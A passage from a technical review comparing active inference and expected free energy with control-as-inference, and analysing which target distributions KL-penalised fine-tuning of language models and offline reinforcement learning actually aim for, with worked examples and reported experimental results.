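*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* compares the two schemes in a small maze, where the agent can collect a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1 at a goal whose location it does not know. Visiting a cue reveals the goal's location but then moves the agent to a random place, so the right next move depends on where it lands. Over 200 episodes, the agent using sophisticated inference visited the cue every time and reached the goal in 94% of episodes. The agent using fixed plans visited the cue in 66% and reached the goal in 61%. It often took the safe reward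 because, like the traveller, it could not count on reacting later.

The drawback is the computation needed to search a tree of actions and outcomes, which grows further when other agents are involved. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the recursion to cooperation by alternating between the agent's own actions and those it expects from its partner.

### Hidden states and the ambiguity term

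In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o|s)$ and keeps a belief, a distribution over the states it might be in. Expected free energy then has an additional term:

$$G(a)=\mathrm{KL}(Q(s|a)\|C(s))+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\left[H(P(o|s))\right].$$

The two terms are usually called risk and ambiguity. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations given the state, so it penalises states in which the senses are unreliable.

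Suppose an agent prefers a lit room and a dark room equally. In the lit room its sensor always gives the same reading, so the ambiguity is 0. In the dark room the sensor gives one of two readings with equal probability, so the ambiguity is 0.693. If the agent is in each room with probability ½, it matches the preferences exactly and its expected free energy is 0.347. The minimum expected free energy is 0.288, which the agent reaches by being in the lit room with probability ⅔.

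That minimum follows from a new target, which combines the preferred distribution with the ambiguity term. Ambiguity is an average over states, so one can absorb it by multiplying each $C(s)$ by $\exp(-H(P(o|s)))$ and rescaling. Expected free energy is then the reverse KL to this new target, plus a constant that is the same for every plan. The equivalence therefore still holds under partial observation, but the agent aims for the new target instead of the distribution its designer specified.

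Da Costa and colleagues extend their results about reward to this setting. The ambiguity term does not grow as β shrinks, so it only affects ties, where the agent favours plans with high state entropy and low ambiguity. The recursion now runs over beliefs instead of states. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) explains that this works because a recursion needs a summary of the past that is enough to predict what comes next, and a belief is such a summary. The theorems require exact beliefs. The published version of sophisticated inference generally approximates them, so the reward it collects depends on how good the approximation is.

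Many papers define preferences over observations instead of states. Expected free energy then becomes

$$G(a)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log C(o)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q(s|o,a)\|Q(s|a))\right].$$

The last average is the expected information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to change the agent's belief. The two versions can rank plans differently when observations leave the state uncertain, even if we derive the preferred observations from the preferred states.

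### The case for directed exploration

Supporters of active inference regard the information term as its main attraction. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as uniting Bayesian decision theory (acting well on one's beliefs) with optimal experimental design (choosing the most informative test). In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) contrast active inference, in which the agent values information and so seeks it out, with Levine's framework, in which the entropy bonus on actions produces only random exploration.

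They trace the difference to where each framework puts the goal. Levine's framework treats the goal as evidence and keeps the agent's model of the world accurate. Active inference instead builds the goal into the agent's prior expectations about what it will observe. This produces the information term, but the model then predicts what the agent wants as well as what is likely, so perception and control are less clearly separated.

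The standard demonstration is a T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue, away from both arms, that reveals which. In the version used by *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, agents whose objective included information gain visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Agents using either of two objectives without it never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. But in a larger task with a key and a locked door, where agents discover what they need as they move around, they succeeded in 89% of episodes with or without the information term.

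Maximising reward can still give an agent a reason to gather information in the T-maze, because the best reward-maximising policy for a POMDP visits the cue if doing so leads to more reward later. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) compares this policy with a naive planner that plans as if it will never update its beliefs. The standard active inference scheme with fixed plans predicts beliefs in the same way as the naive planner, but adds information gain to the reward. Wei proves a bound on how much less reward this scheme earns than the best policy, and concludes that adding information gain helps close the gap.

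On this view, the bonus makes up for a planner's inability to anticipate its own reactions. A recursive planner can anticipate them, so it already counts the useful part of the information, and the bonus is added to that. Wei also notes that the bonus may distract the agent from reward.

### Where does the information term come from?

Active inference rests on the free energy principle, according to which living systems keep their variational free energy low. For a present observation, variational free energy is the sum of how badly the agent's updated beliefs explain the observation and the KL divergence of those beliefs from its earlier ones. Advocates argued that an agent that minimises free energy now must also expect to minimise it in the future, and that expected free energy is the future version of this quantity.

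Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the natural extension of free energy into the future discourages exploration. When the free energy formula is averaged over predicted observations, it still penalises changes in belief, so the agent tries to reach its goals while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy equals this average minus the information gain. Its exploratory term is therefore built into the definition and does not follow from minimising free energy.

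Their second point is that the natural extension is an upper bound on the expected surprise of future observations, so reducing it lowers the limit on how large that surprise can be. Expected free energy is a lower bound when inference is accurate, so reducing it can widen the gap between it and expected surprise without making preferred observations any more likely.

One proposal is to minimise the KL between the predicted and desired joint distributions of states and observations. This is a true divergence, and it reduces to ordinary variational free energy once an observation has been made, so the same objective serves for both perception and planning. It equals expected free energy without the ambiguity term, and it keeps the information gain. If the preferences are over states, only the risk remains, and the agent with the lit and dark rooms goes back to an even split. This is an improvement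 if the aim is to match the stated preferences, but a robot that needs to see where it is going may do better with the ambiguity penalty.

*Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation from optimal control with partial observation, without using the free energy principle. The objective's usefulness therefore does not depend on whether the biological argument for it succeeds.

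### Recent derivations

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) answers the objection by changing the model instead of the objective. It adds three "epistemic priors". The first makes a plan more probable if its future states have high entropy, the second favours states that give clear observations, and the third favours observations that teach the agent about unknown features of its environment. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in the enlarged model then minimises the sum of the plans' average expected free energy and a complexity term that penalises departures from the original model.

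In the small maze with the cue, this method succeeded in every episode, compared with 94% for sophisticated inference. It shows that perception and planning can share one objective, which was part of what Millidge and colleagues had found missing, but not that exploration follows from free energy alone, because the exploration comes from the new priors. The paper explains that it constructs these priors so that the terms add up to expected free energy. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the posterior the agent is trying to compute, so the agent has to solve for both together.

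Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, defend the information term on practical grounds. Other methods add an information bonus and tune its weight for each task. Cooper and Velasquez prove that, when observing does not change the hidden state, recursive expected free energy gives the same policy as maximising reward plus information gain with a weight of exactly 1. On a grid task with 64 cells, their agent succeeded in 66.5% of runs, compared with 2.5% for planning on reward alone over the same horizon. Planning over a short horizon can miss the value of an observation that becomes useful only several steps later, and the bonus compensates for this.

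Fixing the weight at 1 is still a tuning choice, because it treats one unit of reward as equal to one nat of information. Suppose a mechanic faces two equally likely faults. The right repair earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. A test that is right 80% of the time raises this to 0.6 but costs 0.7, so it is not worth buying for the reward alone. The test also yields 0.193 nats of information, and with a weight of 1 this leads the mechanic to buy it, at an average loss of 0.1. If the same money is counted in units a tenth the size, the test costs 7 and adds 6, and 0.193 nats is no longer enough to justify buying it. A weight of 1 corresponds to setting β = 1 in the preferred distribution.

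A small change to the example contradicts part of a proposition in the paper. According to the proposition, when a wrong choice loses more than a right one earns, any weight high enough to make the agent observe also raises its expected reward. If the wrong repair loses 1.1 instead of 1, the test adds 0.63 to the expected reward but still costs 0.7. With any weight above 0.36, the mechanic buys the test and loses an average of 0.07 by doing so. The experiments also show that the fixed weight can be too high. In one of five test environments, where right and wrong answers had equal stakes, Cooper and Velasquez found that a weight of 1 made the agent explore too much. The weight that earned the most reward was 1 in two of the environments and 0.5 in the other three.

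## Fine-tuning language models: which target the KL penalty sets

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and every partial response can arise in only one way. The KL penalties on single tokens therefore add up, on average, to the KL between the fine-tuned model's distribution over whole responses and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the distribution of the model before fine-tuning. For each prompt, the single-choice identity applies exactly, with whole responses as the options. The target is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

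### Prior and evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this target as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it explains the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ stands in for the evidence. Fine-tuning is then a form of variational inference that fits the model to the posterior by minimising reverse KL. For example, suppose a model writes polite replies 20% of the time, and polite replies earn a reward of 1 while others earn 0. At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of a polite reply by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to about 65%.

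This reading gives a reason for the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the best response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper, shows samples from a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris". The model ended up repeating the word as often as possible. One mention was enough for the full reward, so all policies that always mention Paris have the same expected reward, and maximising it neither requires nor prevents the repetition.

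Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. Someone who wants a model that never curses, but otherwise writes as before, can define the target as the reference restricted to texts without curses. (The printed formula swaps the two cases, so it keeps only the texts with curses.) They can then approximate that target by fine-tuning, or produce it exactly, without any training, by sampling from the reference and throwing away every text with a curse. If the result is bad, one can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β, and that it doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training.

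### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also suggests that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. It argues that maximising reward makes models degenerate unless divergence is also minimised, while minimising divergence works well on its own. For example, generative distributional control minimises forward KL to a target, without maximising reward, and gets results comparable to KL-penalised training. The paper concludes that matching a distribution accounts for the success of KL-penalised training.

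The identity weakens this conclusion because the two objectives are equal for every policy. They therefore have the same gradient, so policy-gradient methods such as PPO optimise both at once, and calling the procedure inference does not change the updates. Forward KL is a different objective, but the two directions of KL lead to different policies only when the model cannot represent the target or training stops before reaching it.

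Some commenters on the forum version questioned whether the posterior is the right target. One argued that a policy with zero entropy is often right, because the best action is not random. On this view, someone who wants ten different answers should reward diversity directly, because staying close to web text is a poor substitute. This commenter still valued the KL penalty because it keeps the model exploring and slows changes to the policy enough for the reward model to keep up. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, in which case staying close to existing text is an important protection.

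A third commenter asked about models that query a search engine or talk to a person. Replies from the search engine or person are random transitions that the model doesn't control. As in the gamble from the section on maximum-entropy control, literally conditioning on high reward would make the model act as if it were going to get lucky search results, and if the environment is held fixed, the model can't match the posterior. The Bayesian reading is therefore exact for single responses but only approximate for agents.

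The equivalence also requires an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice such a penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold, but doubts that the formal result covers early stopping or the implicit KL limit inside PPO. A run stopped this way has no target distribution, and its final policy depends on the path training took.

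### Choosing the target first

Generative distributional control starts from a target $q$, such as the model that never curses. It then trains with distributional policy gradients, the method from the single-choice section, which weights each of the model's own responses by $q/\pi$.

Dongyoung Go and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 to f-divergences, which compare two distributions through a convex function $f$ of their ratio, with $f(1)=0$:

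$$D_f=\sum_y q(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right),\qquad \nabla D_f=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

Reducing $D_f$ therefore looks like a policy-gradient update with a reward of $-f'(\pi/q)$, recomputed whenever the policy changes. The table gives this reward for two kinds of mismatch, after subtracting its value at an exact match:

| Divergence | Reward | Response ten times too rare | Response ten times too common |
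|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log(q/\pi)$ | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log((\pi+q)/2\pi)$ | 1.70 | −0.60 |
| Forward KL | $q/\pi-1$ | 9.00 | −0.90 |

All three rewards are zero everywhere once the policy equals the target, so the choice of divergence affects how training approaches the target and handles errors, but doesn't change the target itself. Forward KL gives by far the largest reward to responses to which the policy gives too little probability. But training can only reward responses that are sampled, so in practice even forward KL can't bring back a response that the model never writes.

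FlowRL, the version of trajectory balance for language models, also starts from a target, a distribution proportional to the exponential of the reward, and learns its partition function. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL. For text, this is essentially the maximum-entropy objective with a learned baseline. The usual comparison in this field is GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. In the paper's tests, FlowRL did slightly better than GRPO on visual optimisation puzzles (38.9 against 38.4 on a quality score out of 100) and worse on mathematics (40.2% against 42.5%).

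### Which responses the usual target prefers

GX-Chen and colleagues examine the standard target by comparing two responses at a time. Because $Z$ cancels,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the target makes the higher-reward response $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ (the paper gives 2.6 × 10⁴³). A reward model can easily produce a gap of 0.1 between two essays that most readers would call equally good.

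The KL penalty still preserves full support. With finite rewards and a positive β, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is never zero, so the target includes every response that the reference can write. But full support sets no useful minimum on a response's probability. The worse of the two responses has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a computer that had drawn a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have seen it.

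The formula also gives the β at which the target assigns two regions equal probability. In one of their simulations, one good region had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95, so the crossover should be at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy put more probability on the region with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and on the one with the higher reward at β = 0.1.

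Responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, whatever the value of β, like the tied options in the single-choice section. Suppose a reference model gives two right answers probabilities of 30% and 2%, and a wrong one 68%. For small β, the target gives the right answers 93.75% and 6.25%, which is still 15 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because lowering β never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one.

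This is a milder failure than mode collapse, though, because the rarer answer has tripled in probability, and the chance of seeing it at least once in ten samples has risen from 18% to 48%. If a trained model no longer gives a full-reward answer that the reference gave 2% of the time, the target is not the cause.

### Flattening the target by changing the reward

By the converse from the single-choice section, any target with the right support comes from some reward. GX-Chen and colleagues use this in mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). They choose a threshold for a good response and an anchor $z$, the good response in the batch that is likeliest under the reference. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

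$$r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right),$$

and the others keep their own. All good responses are then equally likely in the target. With the two right answers above and β = 0.001, the rarer one needs a bonus of only 0.001 × log 15 = 0.0027 to bring the odds from 15 to 1 down to even.

They tested MARA in three settings. First, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to print either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up printing a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the reference model. The ordinary target can't fully explain this collapse, because it also favours 1 and some runs ended up printing only 2, so the training process must have contributed. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and still learned the format.

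Second, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on new prompts with a different one:

| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
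| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses. The standard errors are about 0.1 for test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer, so the forward-KL version's lead is fairly convincing and the other version's lead is less so. Semantic diversity fell under every method.

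The third test was drug discovery, where a model writes molecules as strings of characters. In each of two tasks, adding MARA to REINVENT, a leading method, yielded about 4% more distinct high-reward molecules at the lower of two reward thresholds and 11–12% more at the higher one. MARA did not increase diversity on a broader measure. In one task, the molecules covered 59 structural clusters with MARA and 67 with REINVENT alone, though results varied widely between runs.

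A flat target also has a problem when the options are long texts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a response full of nonsense that ends correctly counts as good. Such responses vastly outnumber sensible ones, so a uniform distribution over all good responses would consist almost entirely of nonsense. None of the experiments showed this problem, presumably because training starts at the reference and stops long before it reaches the optimum. MARA's exact target therefore suits short answers and molecules better than essays.

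### Reversing the penalty

Some developers penalise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ instead, hoping to cover more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this forward-KL penalty:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three options from the single-choice section, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the two penalties lead to these optima:

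| β | Penalty | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |
| 1 | Forward KL | 0.225 | 0.327 | 0.448 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.936 |

With the reversed penalty, worse responses lose probability roughly in proportion to β as β falls, instead of exponentially. For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds are about 200 to 1, compared with 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty therefore preserves more variety when rewards differ slightly. When rewards are equal, the denominators are also equal, so the responses keep their reference odds under either penalty.

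The two penalties also differ on options that the reference never takes. The fourth option from the single-choice section has a reward of 100 and a reference probability of zero, so the reverse-KL target gives it zero probability. Forward KL has no penalty term for it, and at β = 1 the optimum gives it 99%.

Despite its name, the forward-KL penalty does not make training equivalent to minimising forward KL to some target. To see why, suppose it did, for a target $h$. The derivative of the penalised reward with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y)+\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, and the derivative of $-\mathrm{KL}(h\|\pi)$ is $h(y)/\pi(y)$. These have to agree up to a scale factor and a constant $c$. Taking the scale factor as 1, that means

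$$h(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+(r(y)-c)\,\pi(y).$$

Unless the reward is the same for every response, $h$ changes with the policy, so it can't be a fixed target. The forward-KL penalty still has a well-defined best policy, but the usual mode-covering arguments about forward KL don't automatically carry over.

### When the code penalises something else

A program can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the KL from samples. With $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled response, the two common estimates are

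$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u.$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ have the same average because $u$ averages 1 under the policy. For a policy of 60/40 and a reference of 50/50, $K_1$ is 0.182 or −0.223 and $K_3$ is 0.016 or 0.027, depending on the outcome sampled. Both average 0.020, but $K_3$ varies far less from sample to sample, which is why people prefer it.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a good estimate of the KL can still have the wrong gradient. A change in the policy affects the average KL by altering both the estimate for each response and how often each response comes up. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the second.

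Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training on mathematics problems. For a single choice, one can work out what each combination minimises on average:

| Estimate | Where it goes | What it minimises | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | Stable |
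| $K_1$ | Loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Loss | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi)$ | Stable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\Vert\pi)$ | Partial or complete collapse |

In the second row, the gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise. The third row, the standard form in GRPO, unintentionally reverses the KL. In a small test, Tang and Munos found that the policy converged to $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\Lambda-r)$ instead of the intended target. They add that $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$, a slightly biased estimate of the KL, has exactly the right gradient in the loss.

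Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and noise caused the collapse in the last row, but the formula there points to a more specific cause. $K_3$ is positive whether a response is more or less common than under the reference, so subtracting it from the reward makes responses that are already too rare even rarer. With a 90/10 policy and an even reference, the reverse KL minus the forward KL is 0.368 − 0.511 = −0.143, so the penalty becomes a bonus for drifting from the reference. The bonus has no upper limit, since dropping a response makes the forward KL infinite.

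Of the two stable options, putting $K_1$ in the reward scored higher than putting $K_3$ in the loss. With β = 0.05, the relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The tests measured accuracy, which generally fell as β rose, so they don't show which model was closer to its target.

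In a long response, an early token affects which later tokens the model has to choose between, but most code applies the loss token by token without accounting for this effect. According to Tang and Munos, the token-level version of $K_3$ in the loss does not give the gradient of any known divergence between whole responses. The formula with Λ is therefore exact for a single choice but only a rough guide for a long response.

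### Training without a penalty

Plain reward maximisation has no fixed target distribution. If every answer is simply right or wrong, however, it is closely related to matching a target that moves with the policy. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer and $\pi^+$ the policy's own distribution over right answers, which equals $\pi/p$ for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi)=\sum_y\pi^+(y)\log\frac{1}{p}=-\log p.$$

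*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to interpret MaxRL, a method that maximises $\log p$ instead of $p$. MaxRL amounts to training the model to imitate its own successes. For a single prompt, $\log p$ and $p$ rise together, so the two methods push the model in the same direction. With many prompts, they weight the prompts differently.

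Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MaxRL and derived it from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. To include more, they sample $N$ responses and average $\nabla\log\pi$ over the successful ones alone, which on average gives exactly the first $N$ terms. The table shows how much weight a prompt's success rate receives under each method:

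| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 samples | Exact $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both nearly solved and hard prompts because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which is small when almost all sampled answers succeed or almost all fail.

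In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128. On language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with a single sample. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answer, GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to match MaxRL. At large $k$, GRPO's pass@k fell below the untrained model's, while MaxRL's was higher than both in seven of eight comparisons.

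### How a moving target narrows

Training a model on its own correct answers does nothing to preserve their variety. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal step, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The policy's distribution over correct answers, $\pi^+$, therefore does not change.

Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't have this property, even without noise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves that when a policy has one adjustable score per outcome, the log-odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

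$$p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the outcome's probability and $a_i$ its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have equal rewards above the average, the likelier one pulls ahead. Applied to the answers with probabilities 30%, 2% and 68% (the last one wrong), this rule raises the odds between the two right answers from 15 to 1 to about 62 to 1 by the time 90% of responses are right, and to about 200 to 1 at 99%. The paper describes such growth as exponential and inevitable. In this example it slows down as the success rate rises, because $a_i$ shrinks towards zero, and if all the answers had been right from the start, nothing would have moved.

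Sampling noise narrows the target further. Huang and colleagues isolate this effect by repeatedly training a model on its own samples, all with a reward of 1. On average an update changes nothing, but each one moves the model a little. Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability, and a noisy update moves the split to 60/40 in one direction or the other. The expected probabilities are unchanged, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. The next update starts from the new split, so the drops in entropy accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is concave along the possible updates. The same argument predicts that entropy falls even if every sample earns −1, and their experiment confirmed this, although punishing common responses might be expected to spread the model out.

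Lower total entropy doesn't always mean less variety among right answers, which is the variety that needs protecting. Total entropy is the entropy of whether an answer is right, plus the average entropy within the right and wrong groups, weighted by how often each occurs. In their runs, wrong answers were usually several times as varied as right ones. With entropies of 10 for right answers and 40 for wrong ones, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% cuts the total from 34.5 to 16.5 without changing the entropy within either group.

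Their remedy, conditional KL regularisation, penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+)$, where $\pi^+$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+$ are the policy and the reference restricted to right answers, so the model can abandon wrong answers without increasing the penalty. A policy that is always right and keeps the reference's odds among right answers maximises the reward and makes the penalty zero, so it is optimal at every positive β. The ordinary KL target only approaches this policy as β goes to zero. In the example, the policy gives the two right answers probabilities of 93.75% and 6.25%, so conditional KL, unlike MARA, leaves the odds at 15 to 1.

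The experiments compared conditional and ordinary KL penalties by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. A conditional penalty with weight 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with weight 0.3, and reached higher accuracy throughout 20 passes over the data. Models without a penalty did better on problems similar to the training set, but their pass@k collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. Conditional KL generalised better than ordinary KL of similar strength. Almost all of these results are curves from one small model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

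### Matching a target within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to reverse KL and proposes DMPO, which approximates forward KL. For each group of sampled responses, Li and colleagues define a target distribution proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, with temperature α near 1. They compare this target with the model's relative preferences within the group and add the mean squared difference to the GRPO loss.

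Their diagnosis conflicts with that of GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that a flexible model can match a target with several modes under either direction of KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the target, and that GRPO without a penalty corresponds to a temperature of zero. DMPO changes both the target and the divergence, so its results can't show which diagnosis is right.

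The new target also differs from the one its designers describe. They state that a perfect match makes the model sample responses in proportion to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, but they measure the model's preferences by the average log-probability per token, to avoid a bias towards short responses. If two responses of 400 tokens have rewards that differ by 0.1, a match at α = 1 requires their average log-probabilities to differ by 0.1 per token, so their total log-probabilities differ by 40. The response with the higher reward is then $e^{40}$ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times as likely as the other, instead of the intended 1.1 times. Responses with equal rewards become equally likely only if their lengths are also equal.

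The tests used 7-billion-parameter models and problems such as finding short routes or large cliques, where valid solutions are common and good ones are rare. The score on the puzzles is solution quality relative to a standard solver, and on the other tasks it is accuracy:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with images | 15.7 | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Puzzles in text | 14.6 | 40.1 | 43.9 |
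| Mathematics | 30.0 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| Other visual reasoning, after training on puzzles | 34.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 |

The paper reports a gain of 2.3 points over the untrained model on the last task, but the gain over GRPO is 0.3. The matching term alone scored 38.5 on the image puzzles, no better than GRPO, so the improvement depends on combining the two. These scores measure the quality of the solutions, not how many different ones the model finds. The only figure related to diversity in the paper's account of training is entropy, which was lower for DMPO than for GRPO.

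## Learning from fixed data

The fine-tuning methods in the previous section sample new responses throughout training and evaluate them. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's old treatment records or a set of human comparisons that a company has bought, without gathering more data. In this setting, a penalty for departing from the data both defines a target distribution and keeps the agent away from actions whose results nobody recorded.

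### Staying close to a log

Suppose the coin-tossing operator of the workshop machine has left behind a long log with occupancy $\omega_D$. A new operator who can't experiment might look for the occupancy ω that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\|\omega_D).$$

By the identity for a single choice, the target is the log reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. At β = 1, this target has the machine in fast mode 70.3% of the time and under repair 3.8% of the time. No operator can produce this distribution, because under any policy the machine spends 0.4 times as much time under repair as in fast mode, so 70.3% in fast mode would require 28.1% under repair.

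| Occupancy | Slow | Fast | Repair | Reward | KL from log | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log itself | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 1.250 | 0 | 1.250 |
| Tilted log (unreachable) | 0.259 | 0.703 | 0.038 | 1.665 | 0.189 | 1.477 |
| Policy with the tilted log's action probabilities | 0.208 | 0.566 | 0.226 | 1.339 | 0.098 | 1.242 |
| Best reachable | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.195 | 1.292 | 0.021 | 1.272 |

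A policy that copies the tilted log's action probabilities runs the machine fast on 73% of the days when it is up. It scores 1.242, which is worse than the old operator's policy. The best policy runs fast on only 61% of those days because it accounts for the repairs that fast running causes.

### The dual behind the DICE methods

To find the best reachable occupancy, one can attach a price $\nu(s)$, a Lagrange multiplier, to each state's flow condition, and add to the objective

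$$\sum_s\nu(s)\left[(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma F(s)-\omega(s)\right].$$

The bracket is zero for every reachable occupancy, so the addition changes nothing there. The inflow $F(s)$ is itself a sum over state-action pairs. Collecting the terms that belong to each pair gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nu]+\mathbb{E}_\omega[e_\nu]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\|\omega_D),\qquad e_\nu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

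For fixed prices, this is the single choice again, with $e_\nu$ in place of the reward. Its solution is the log reweighted by $\exp(e_\nu/\beta)$. What remains is to find the prices that minimise

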